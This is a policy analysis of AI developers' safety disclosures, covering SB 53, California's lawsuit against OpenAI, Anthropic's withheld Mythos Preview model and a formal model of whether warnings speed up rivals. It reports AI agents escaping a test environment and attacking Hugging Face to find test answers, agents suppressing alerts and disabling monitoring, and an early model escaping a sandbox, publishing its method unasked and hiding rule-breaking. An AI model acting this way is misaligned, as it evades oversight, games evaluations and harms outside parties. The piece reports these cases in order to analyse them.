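Google has become much more punctual in publishing model cards. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were last updated on the days Google released the models (18 November 2025, 17 December 2025 and 19 February 2026), so none of them came out late. Because the first two releases came before SB 53 took effect, the law's taking effect can't fully explain the change, though Google knew it was coming.

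xAI now documents its models too, but not always by the time the public can use them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and the model's capabilities in weapons-related science, hacking and manipulation. It is dated 7 April 2026, and xAI had opened a beta version to the public in February. Unless xAI published an earlier edition, people were using the model for several weeks without a card. A "beta" label may raise the same question as Google's "experimental" one, and under SB 53 the answer depends on whether xAI offered the beta mainly for evaluation.

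### How legal duties change the signal

In 2025, publishing a safety report on launch day set a company apart from some of its competitors. SB 53 requires all large developers to do this, so it no longer distinguishes careful developers from less careful ones. To stand out, a large developer has to do more than the law requires, for example by naming its outside testers or stating in advance which results would stop a release.

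At the same time, the law makes some statements more believable. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. In the earlier example, a careless company could buy a set of easy tests for 3 units and gain trust worth 5. If misrepresenting those tests now brings a one-in-three chance of a penalty of 9, its expected cost rises from 3 to 6, which is more than it gains. An honest company still spends 2 and gains 5. But the careless company can avoid the penalty by making its claims too vague to be false.

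Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks. A company that publishes an ambitious framework without meaning to follow it now risks a fine, so such a framework is a better signal than it was in 2023. A company can still reduce the risk by promising little. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised xAI for setting its limit on dishonesty at just under half of the answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

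SB 53's fines are small for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. Bad publicity, court orders and the cost of an investigation are likely to matter more.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case centres on an attack in July by about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents, which ran on experimental OpenAI models, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to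 a cybersecurity test.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had said that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. The difference doesn't prove deception, because a company might reasonably publish only its more serious incidents, but readers would need to know that.

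OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately, which could be true even if every competitor had the same problem.

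California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be only $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could be far higher if the court counted each person who read a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost it much more.

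Part of the case against OpenAI comes from its own publications. Bonta cites its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research it published a month later showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. As with Meta's list of books, a candid disclosure gave a plaintiff useful evidence. Other companies may respond by publishing fewer such findings, and SB 53 would only partly prevent that. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many less serious escapes will therefore become known only if the company discloses them, the victim notices, or an investigator demands the records.

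## Claude Mythos Preview: publishing a danger while withholding the model

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI released models without safety reports. Anthropic did the opposite on 7 April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, mainly because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity.

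No promise obliged Anthropic to withhold the model. It explains in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. Anthropic could therefore start selling the model whenever it liked, as it could have with the early version of Claude that it held back in 2022. This time it announced the decision when it made it, so outsiders didn't have to rely on a later account. California's SB 53 may have required parts of the card, if supplying a model to about 50 organisations counts as deployment.

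### What Anthropic disclosed and what it held back

Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a benchmark drawn from hacking competitions. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic later revised the older model's score to 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so the lead may have been closer to 9 points than 16.

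Anthropic also published an outside tester's findings that the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial network or find a new way out of a well-configured sandbox (an isolated environment for running software).

Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing behavior by early versions of the model. In one test, it asked an early version to escape from a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admitted that it had not understood these risks when it first let its staff use the model, and said it had seen no clear case of such concealment in the final version. A company that wanted only to look safe might have left all this out, although reporting that a model could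 escape also advertises its abilities.

Rivals could see how well the model performed but learned little about how Anthropic had achieved this. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) found that the model beat the best competitor on all but one of the benchmarks with comparable scores, by a median of 13.1 points where it led. Anthropic described the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, which is about as vague as the summaries companies publish under California's AB 2013.

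Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples of what the model had found, all of which the software's maintainers had already dealt with. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a group of flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

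More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic withheld the details because publishing them would have shown criminals where the flaws were. For many flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash of its written account, a short code computed from the text with a standard formula. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but changing even one word produces a different code. When Anthropic eventually publishes an account, readers can compute its code and confirm that Anthropic had written exactly that account by April.

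A hash does not show that the report is correct. Suppose a company published 100 hashes, 40 of them for reports that turned out to be mistaken, and later released only the other 60 reports. Every report readers saw would be accurate and match its hash. Readers could discover the failures only by counting the hashes for which no report appeared.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

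Security researchers normally handle this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers so that they can write a patch (a correction). The finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

Anthropic follows this convention but adds checks because AI models also report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers have asked for reports without waiting for these checks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update with the same title as the launch page, gives the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects.

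| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are real and serious as often as the checked ones, about 62% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, are both. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the flaws reported to them. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Withholding the model gave defenders more time, but by late May they had fixed only a small share of the flaws it had found in open-source software.

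The convention also delays the evidence. In April, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws from a few examples, because the company couldn't responsibly publish the rest.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic went nine weeks without general sales of Mythos Preview before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability with new safeguards, on 9 June. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because customers could still buy Anthropic's other models. The company also promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

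The free use cost Anthropic less than its face value. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, but only $10 and $50 for the models that replaced it in June. At the June prices, $100 million of use would have been worth $40 million, and running the computers presumably cost less than that.

Anthropic also kept using the model internally. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Even so, it was withholding from competitors a tool that sped up its own research, which makes the delay less of a sacrifice than it looked.

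Limited computing capacity may also have contributed to the decision to withhold the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to remove that model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had capacity to spare. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it lost fewer sales by waiting. This is a guess, since Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason.

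The political consequences came in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, released three days earlier, or Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted defenders. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow workaround, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release.

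The order concerned Fable's safeguards, so the April announcement may not have caused it. But Anthropic had spent two months warning officials about such models, and anyone who believed the warning had more reason to worry about a workaround. Wagenhofer's model describes this risk of provoking an outside party.

Anthropic also gained a lot from the announcement. It got worldwide publicity, and some of the largest technology companies began using its model on their most important systems and might pay for it once their free credits ran out. It also gained influence over how the industry would handle flaws found by AI. It promised recommendations on patching and disclosure and was already discussing the model with American officials.

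### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Two weeks later, on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to threatening people with a bomb and adding that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away, not a price it was charging. Altman also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands. As the head of Anthropic's main competitor, he had an interest in playing down its model, but he could still be right.

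His charge could mean that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do, or that it withheld a capable model mainly to attract attention. Independent tests can show whether it exaggerated. Its motive is harder to establish, because an accurate warning can also be good advertising. The best evidence would be internal documents from before the announcement, showing how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose and whether it had the capacity to serve more customers. Without those, outsiders can look at how it widened access. Keeping the dangerous abilities restricted until it had better safeguards would suggest that it feared misuse, since a company that mainly wanted publicity would have little reason to keep them restricted once the publicity faded.

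### What independent tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The Decoder reports that a newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

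AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore support Anthropic's claim that the model was a clear advance, but they don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of that trend.

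The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE said even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

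Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Its advantage in finding flaws may have come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Both save human reviewers a lot of time.

The announcement was therefore a strong signal of capability. A company without such a model could have hired experts to find a few old flaws, but it could hardly have supplied the 1,587 that reviewers, mostly from outside firms, confirmed were real. It also couldn't have passed AISI's tests.

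### How Anthropic widened access

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5, which hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker model |
| 21 August | Business customers, through a tool that scans their code and suggests patches |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

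Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the June expansion, which required each new organisation to meet security conditions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the August tool. It returns findings and suggested fixes but does not let the customer give the model other instructions, so someone who wanted help with an attack would get little from it.

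These steps fit a real concern about misuse. Six months after the announcement, Anthropic was still vetting people before giving them the model's full hacking abilities. It also accepted some commercial damage, since Fable's safeguards sometimes blocked harmless requests and business customers had to let Anthropic store their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. If Anthropic had only wanted attention in April, it would have had little reason to keep inconveniencing its customers in June.

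The timing of Fable's release is harder to reconcile with the warning. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough, although AISI, in a brief test, had made progress towards a general way around them. Anthropic may have finished the necessary work in those 18 days. Competition may also have hurried the release, since GPT-5.5 was already available and Anthropic risked losing customers to OpenAI each week it waited.

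### The precedent of GPT-2

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model That's Too Dangerous* (2026) compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter model in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

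Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get press coverage, and complained that researchers couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published a replica of the full model in August, so OpenAI's delay can't explain why there was no obvious harm that autumn.

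GPT-2 is a good reason to doubt developers' predictions of misuse. OpenAI was predicting how people would use fluent text, which nobody could test in advance. Anthropic also predicted misuse, but it based its predictions on flaws that maintainers could confirm and abilities that AISI could measure. OpenAI also gave up little revenue by waiting, because it had no commercial language model to sell in early 2019, whereas Anthropic had paying customers who would have bought Mythos Preview.

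### How OpenAI responded

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes its models' restrictions for vetted security workers. The programme would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Those who passed the strictest checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI named the first participating organisations two days later in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). On 7 May it announced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also for vetted defenders (Vaughan, *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, 2026).

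Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's apparent "answer" to Mythos, but he was guessing at OpenAI's motive. OpenAI had launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February, two months before Anthropic's announcement (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to prepare for its own more capable models, and it did not mention Anthropic. However, it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Project Glasswing's short list of partners.

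A week is very little time to train, test and launch a model, so OpenAI had probably started work on GPT-5.4-Cyber before 7 April. OpenAI could still have brought the announcement forward. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a formal analysis of such warnings, Ding (2026) notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI may have reacted to the benchmark scores rather than the warning, since Anthropic published both on the same day.

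### A rumour that moved OpenAI

OpenAI has described one case in which news of outside progress did change its plans. On 8 September 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said it began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and set its new model to work on the others.

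The rumours cost nothing to spread and came with no proof, yet OpenAI acted on them within days. But OpenAI had a suitable model ready, and using it on different problems is much cheaper than bringing forward a large training run. The rumours also included no warning of danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, disputes OpenAI's account. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he alleges that OpenAI already had a team on Navier–Stokes and, after learning of the pair's work, concentrated on the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI denied all the allegations, the magazine reports. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI had heard and who deserves the credit, but both say that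 OpenAI redirected its research after hearing of other people's progress.

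## A formal model of whether safety warnings speed up rivals

Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview had made OpenAI hurry. Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China approached the problem theoretically in a November 2026 paper, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. It works out when a warning that contains no technical secrets would give a rival reason to speed up its research, and whether the warning still makes an accident less likely.

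### What the two labs know

Lab A has tested a new model and may have found evidence of a danger, which outsiders can check. A may also be ahead of its rival, lab B, meaning that A has reached a technical milestone but B could still catch up. A can publish a warning only if it has the evidence, so it can't invent a danger. The warning does not mention A's progress.

Defenders use the warning to reduce the danger, for example by patching software. Lab B sees only whether Lab A has warned. It then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, perhaps by starting a training run early.

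| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ding's example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that A is ahead, given that it has found a danger | 0.7 |
| u | How likely B must think it that A is ahead before speeding up pays | 0.6 |
| b | What A gains from warning | 4 or 7 |
| K_H | What A loses if B speeds up and A is ahead | 3 |
| K_L | What A loses if B speeds up and A is not ahead | 1 |

B can learn something about A's progress from the warning because more advanced projects find dangers more often. In the example, A is ahead in 70% of cases where it has found a danger and 10% of cases where it has not.

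The value of *u* comes from B's gains and losses. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is ahead and nothing otherwise. Either way, B loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 if it knows about the danger, because rushing raises the chance of an accident that would harm B too. After a warning, B therefore benefits from speeding up only if it puts the chance that A is ahead above 6/10. Without a warning, B keeps to its schedule, since most projects find no danger and few of those are ahead.

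A's gain *b* includes the benefit of avoiding an accident and any outside reward, such as a government payment. *K_H* is larger than *K_L* because a lab with a lead has more to lose when its rival hurries. A also bears the cost of preparing the warning, for instance by having the evidence checked and removing details that would help attackers. This cost varies by case, and in the example any amount from 0 to 12 is equally likely.

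### Why the rival speeds up only some of the time

Let *x* be the probability that B speeds up after a warning. A lab warns if preparing the warning costs less than *b* − *K_H x* when it is ahead, or less than *b* − *K_L x* when it is not. When *b* is 4, the results for three values of *x* are as follows.

| How often B speeds up after a warning | Labs that are ahead and warn | Other labs that warn | Share of warnings that come from labs that are ahead |
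|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.3% | 33.3% | 70% |
| 60.6% of the time | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60% |
| Always | 8.3% | 25.0% | 44% |

(The percentages in the two middle columns count only labs that have found a danger.)

If B never sped up, 70% of warnings would come from labs that are ahead. That is above B's threshold of 60%, so B would do better by speeding up. If B always sped up, more of the labs that are ahead would stay silent, and only 44% of warnings would come from them, so B would do better by keeping to its schedule. In the only stable outcome, B speeds up some of the time and exactly 60% of warnings come from labs that are ahead, so B gains nothing by changing how often it speeds up.

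To find that outcome in general, set the odds that a warning comes from a lab that is ahead equal to the odds at which B is indifferent:

q(b − K_H x) / [(1 − q)(b − K_L x)] = u / (1 − u).

Solving for *x* gives *x* = *b*/*b*†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

In the example, *b*† is 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, so with a gain of 4, B speeds up after 4/6.6, or 60.6%, of warnings. If *b* is above 6.6, B speeds up after every warning. The formula applies only when *q* is greater than *u*. Otherwise B never speeds up, because too few of the labs that find dangers are ahead.

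In this model the labs with the best position in the race are the most likely to keep quiet, whereas in Verrecchia's model the companies with the best news disclose it. B can check the evidence, so it can trust that the danger is real, but it should treat a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of a lead than the discovery alone would be.

### How rewards for warning can raise the risk

In Ding's example, defenders who receive a warning cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points. If B speeds up when the danger is real, the probability rises by 4 points. A warning therefore reduces risk on average if B speeds up less than three-quarters of the time, which is the case when *b* is below 4.95.

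| A's gain from warning (b) | Part that is an outside reward | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in the overall probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 11.4% | −0.020 points |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 points |
| 4 | 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.024 points |
| 7 | 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 points |

The changes are small because only a fifth of projects find a danger and most of those never lead to a warning. Without any warnings, the overall probability of an accident would be 3.6%.

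A lab that receives no outside reward warns only because an accident would hurt it too. An accident would cost A 25, so it warns only if

25 × (0.03 − 0.04x) > cost of preparing the warning + expected loss from a shrinking lead.

Neither cost on the right can be negative, so the bracket on the left must be positive, which means defenders reduce the risk by more than pursuit adds to it. If pursuit had the larger effect, a warning would impose these costs on A and make its own accident more likely, so A would stay silent. In the model, therefore, any warning a lab gives without a reward lowers the risk.

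Large rewards remove this safeguard. When *b* is 7, B always speeds up, so each warning raises the risk by one point. That lowers A's payoff by 0.25, and by another 2 if A is ahead and loses part of its lead. The reward of 6.25 exceeds these losses combined, so A warns whenever the burden of preparing the warning is small enough, even though the warning leaves everyone less safe.

A small reward can still help. A lab considers only its own losses from an accident, so without a reward it warns less often than would be best for everybody. In the example, the reward that reduces risk most is 1.725. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and co-authors, similarly finds that when firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, policies promoting disclosure across the board can backfire and a moderate subsidy works best.

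An official who monitored only the warnings might not notice that a reward had become too large. If *b* rises from 2 to 6, the warnings remain accurate and 60% of them still come from labs that are ahead, but the share followed by pursuit rises from 30% to 91%. Labs also issue three times as many warnings, so pursuit becomes nine times as common. The share of warnings from labs that are ahead stays at exactly 60% only because Ding assumes a single threshold for B. If speeding up were harder for some rivals than for others, that share would rise a little with the reward.

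With no reward, a second outcome is possible, in which nobody warns. If B took any warning as proof that A was ahead, it would always speed up, and even a lab that was not ahead would lose 1 by warning and gain only 0.75. Ding rules this out by arguing that B should assume an unexpected warning came from a lab that is not ahead, because such labs lose less from pursuit. Real companies may not reason so carefully, and an industry in which nobody has ever issued a warning could stay silent for a long time.

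### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose A can also report a danger privately to defenders, without B finding out. Ding assumes that private reports reach fewer defenders and so cut the risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the same outside reward as before, A gains 3.75 from a private report and 4 from a public warning.

A lab that is ahead will warn publicly only if the extra gain of 0.25 is at least as large as its expected loss from pursuit, which is 3*x* if B speeds up after a share *x* of public warnings. If that share were above 8.3%, every lab that was ahead would report privately instead. Public warnings would then come only from labs that were not ahead, and B would have no reason to speed up. B therefore speeds up after 8.3% of public warnings (0.25/3), compared with 60.6% when A could only warn publicly. About a third of the labs that are ahead and report a danger do so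 privately, and 60% of public warnings still come from labs that are ahead.

The table compares this arrangement with other reporting rules. Ding calculated the results for public warnings alone and for both channels together. The other rows are calculated with the same numbers.

| Reporting rule | Dangers reported | Public warnings followed by pursuit | Change in the probability of an accident |
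|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 21% | 60.6% | −0.02 points |
| Voluntary, private only | 31% | n/a | −0.13 points |
| Voluntary, either channel | 32% | 8.3% | −0.16 points |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | 100% | +0.20 points |
| Compulsory and private | 100% | n/a | −0.40 points |

Compulsory public reporting does worst because labs that are ahead can no longer stay silent. B then knows that 70% of the labs reporting dangers are ahead, so it always speeds up. Compulsory private reporting does best, but the calculation assumes that labs keep testing as before, and a lab that must report whatever it finds may search less thoroughly for dangers.

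The benefit of offering both channels also depends on how similar their rewards are. Suppose A gained favourable publicity worth 1 from a public warning but none from a private report. A's total gain would then be 1.25 higher from a public warning, and pursuit would follow 42% of public warnings. If the difference were greater than 3, no lab would use the private channel, because even certain pursuit would lower a leading lab's payoff by only 3. Private reports can't earn publicity, so a government that wants them may have to reward them in some other way.

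### How much depends on the assumptions

Ding's warning certifies only a danger, but Anthropic published Mythos Preview's benchmark scores on the same day as its warning. If B could tell from the warning whether A was ahead, it would speed up after every warning from a lab that was ahead and ignore the rest. Among labs that had found a danger, with *b* at 4, only 8.3% of those that were ahead would warn, compared with 33.3% of the others. The risk would fall by 0.05 points, somewhat more than in Ding's version, but outsiders would hear very little from the labs with the most advanced models.

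The assumption that both labs suffer from an accident matters more. Many victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no connection to either lab, and a lab might expect to survive the consequences, which alone would make it warn less. It would be worse if a warning mainly protected the lab's own users while pursuit endangered other people, because the lab could then gain from a warning that raised the total risk, even without a reward.

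In the model, publicity and protection from legal penalties are both outside rewards. The warning about Mythos Preview brought Anthropic publicity, so the result that unrewarded warnings reduce risk gives little reassurance about warnings like it. The warning didn't necessarily increase the risk, since modest rewards can also reduce it.

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, not from data, and the results are sensitive to them. With *b* at 4, pursuit follows 35% of warnings if *q* is 0.65, 60.6% if *q* is 0.7, and 95% if *q* is 0.8. The last figure is high enough that warnings raise the risk. Nobody has measured how often an AI company that finds a dangerous capability is also ahead of its rivals, let alone to within a few percentage points.

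Ding shows that some of the logic holds more generally: higher rewards still bring both more warnings and more pursuit under other reasonable assumptions about how much warnings cost to prepare, and when rivals differ from one another. To test this on real companies, researchers would need confidential records of dangers the companies found but did not publish. They would also have to compare a rival's actions with its plans before the warning, and separate faster research from purely defensive steps. OpenAI's decision to widen access for security workers in April 2026 may have been purely defensive, in which case it would not count as pursuit even if Anthropic's warning had caused it.

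### When news of a lead discourages rivals

B hurries in this model because it can still catch up. Ding notes that if A's lead were too large to overcome, learning of it would discourage B instead. Leading labs would then gain from warning, so they would warn more often than other labs, and B should treat a warning as stronger evidence of a lead.

In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) examines when a firm would want to discourage a rival in this way. In the model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away the technology, as a phone maker might by publishing a video of a working prototype. A rival that has made no breakthrough is discouraged and invests less, but a rival that has already made one learns that the race is close and works harder. That rival then keeps its own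 breakthrough secret, so the firm that revealed first knows less about the race than its rival does.

Whether revealing a breakthrough is worthwhile depends on how hard the research is. If breakthroughs take a long time, the rival is probably still behind and will stay there for a while, so a firm reveals its success at once. If breakthroughs come easily, the rival will soon catch up, and neither firm reveals anything. At intermediate difficulty, a successful firm would rather wait for the other to reveal first.

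Leading AI companies' models are often close in ability. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend in hacking ability than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By Kocourek's reasoning, news from one leading company is more likely to spur a close rival than to discourage it, which supports Ding's assumption for leading companies. A developer that is years behind might react differently.

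Some evidence comes from drug companies, which disclose when they start clinical trials. Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors’ Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies invested less in a field of medicine after strong rivals disclosed early trials there, but more after weak rivals did. News from a weak rival may show that a field is promising without suggesting that it is too late to compete. The same may be true in AI, though AI companies can often match a rival's model within months, while drug companies face years of trials and can protect a lead with patents.

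Companies may also time their announcements to influence competitors. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) models a leading firm that announces a pending patent partly to influence a follower's research spending. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can make firms hide intermediate breakthroughs. If AI companies expect an enormous prize for being first, they have more reason to keep quiet about any danger that would reveal their progress.

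### Proposals for confidential reporting

Two years before Ding's paper, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a confidential reporting system for the United States. They interviewed 66 experts and modeled the system on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. They use "dual-use" for capabilities that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, such as help with hacking or building weapons. Some of these could also help defenders. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers who found such a capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably within the government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders, such as the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure.

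In their example, a company discovers partway through training that its model is much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and the government's cybersecurity agency confirms the result. The company tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, a hostile state develops a similar model and attacks, but does little damage. The later case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was similar. Anthropic also gave defenders early access in 2026, but it told the public, including its rivals, at the same time.

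O'Brien, Ee and colleagues found several obstacles to reporting. Companies feared that the government would leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations. A company whose model could work out classified nuclear information might break the law by reporting it. Researchers outside the companies had no obvious place to send a report, and many employees had signed nondisclosure agreements. These obstacles would remain even if rivals never saw the reports, so the proposal also calls for legal protection and secure ways to send reports.

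Unlike Ding's private channel, the proposal would not always keep rivals uninformed. Its list of defenders includes other AI companies, and the government might want to check whether their models had the same capability. A competitor that received such an enquiry could guess that another company's model had it.

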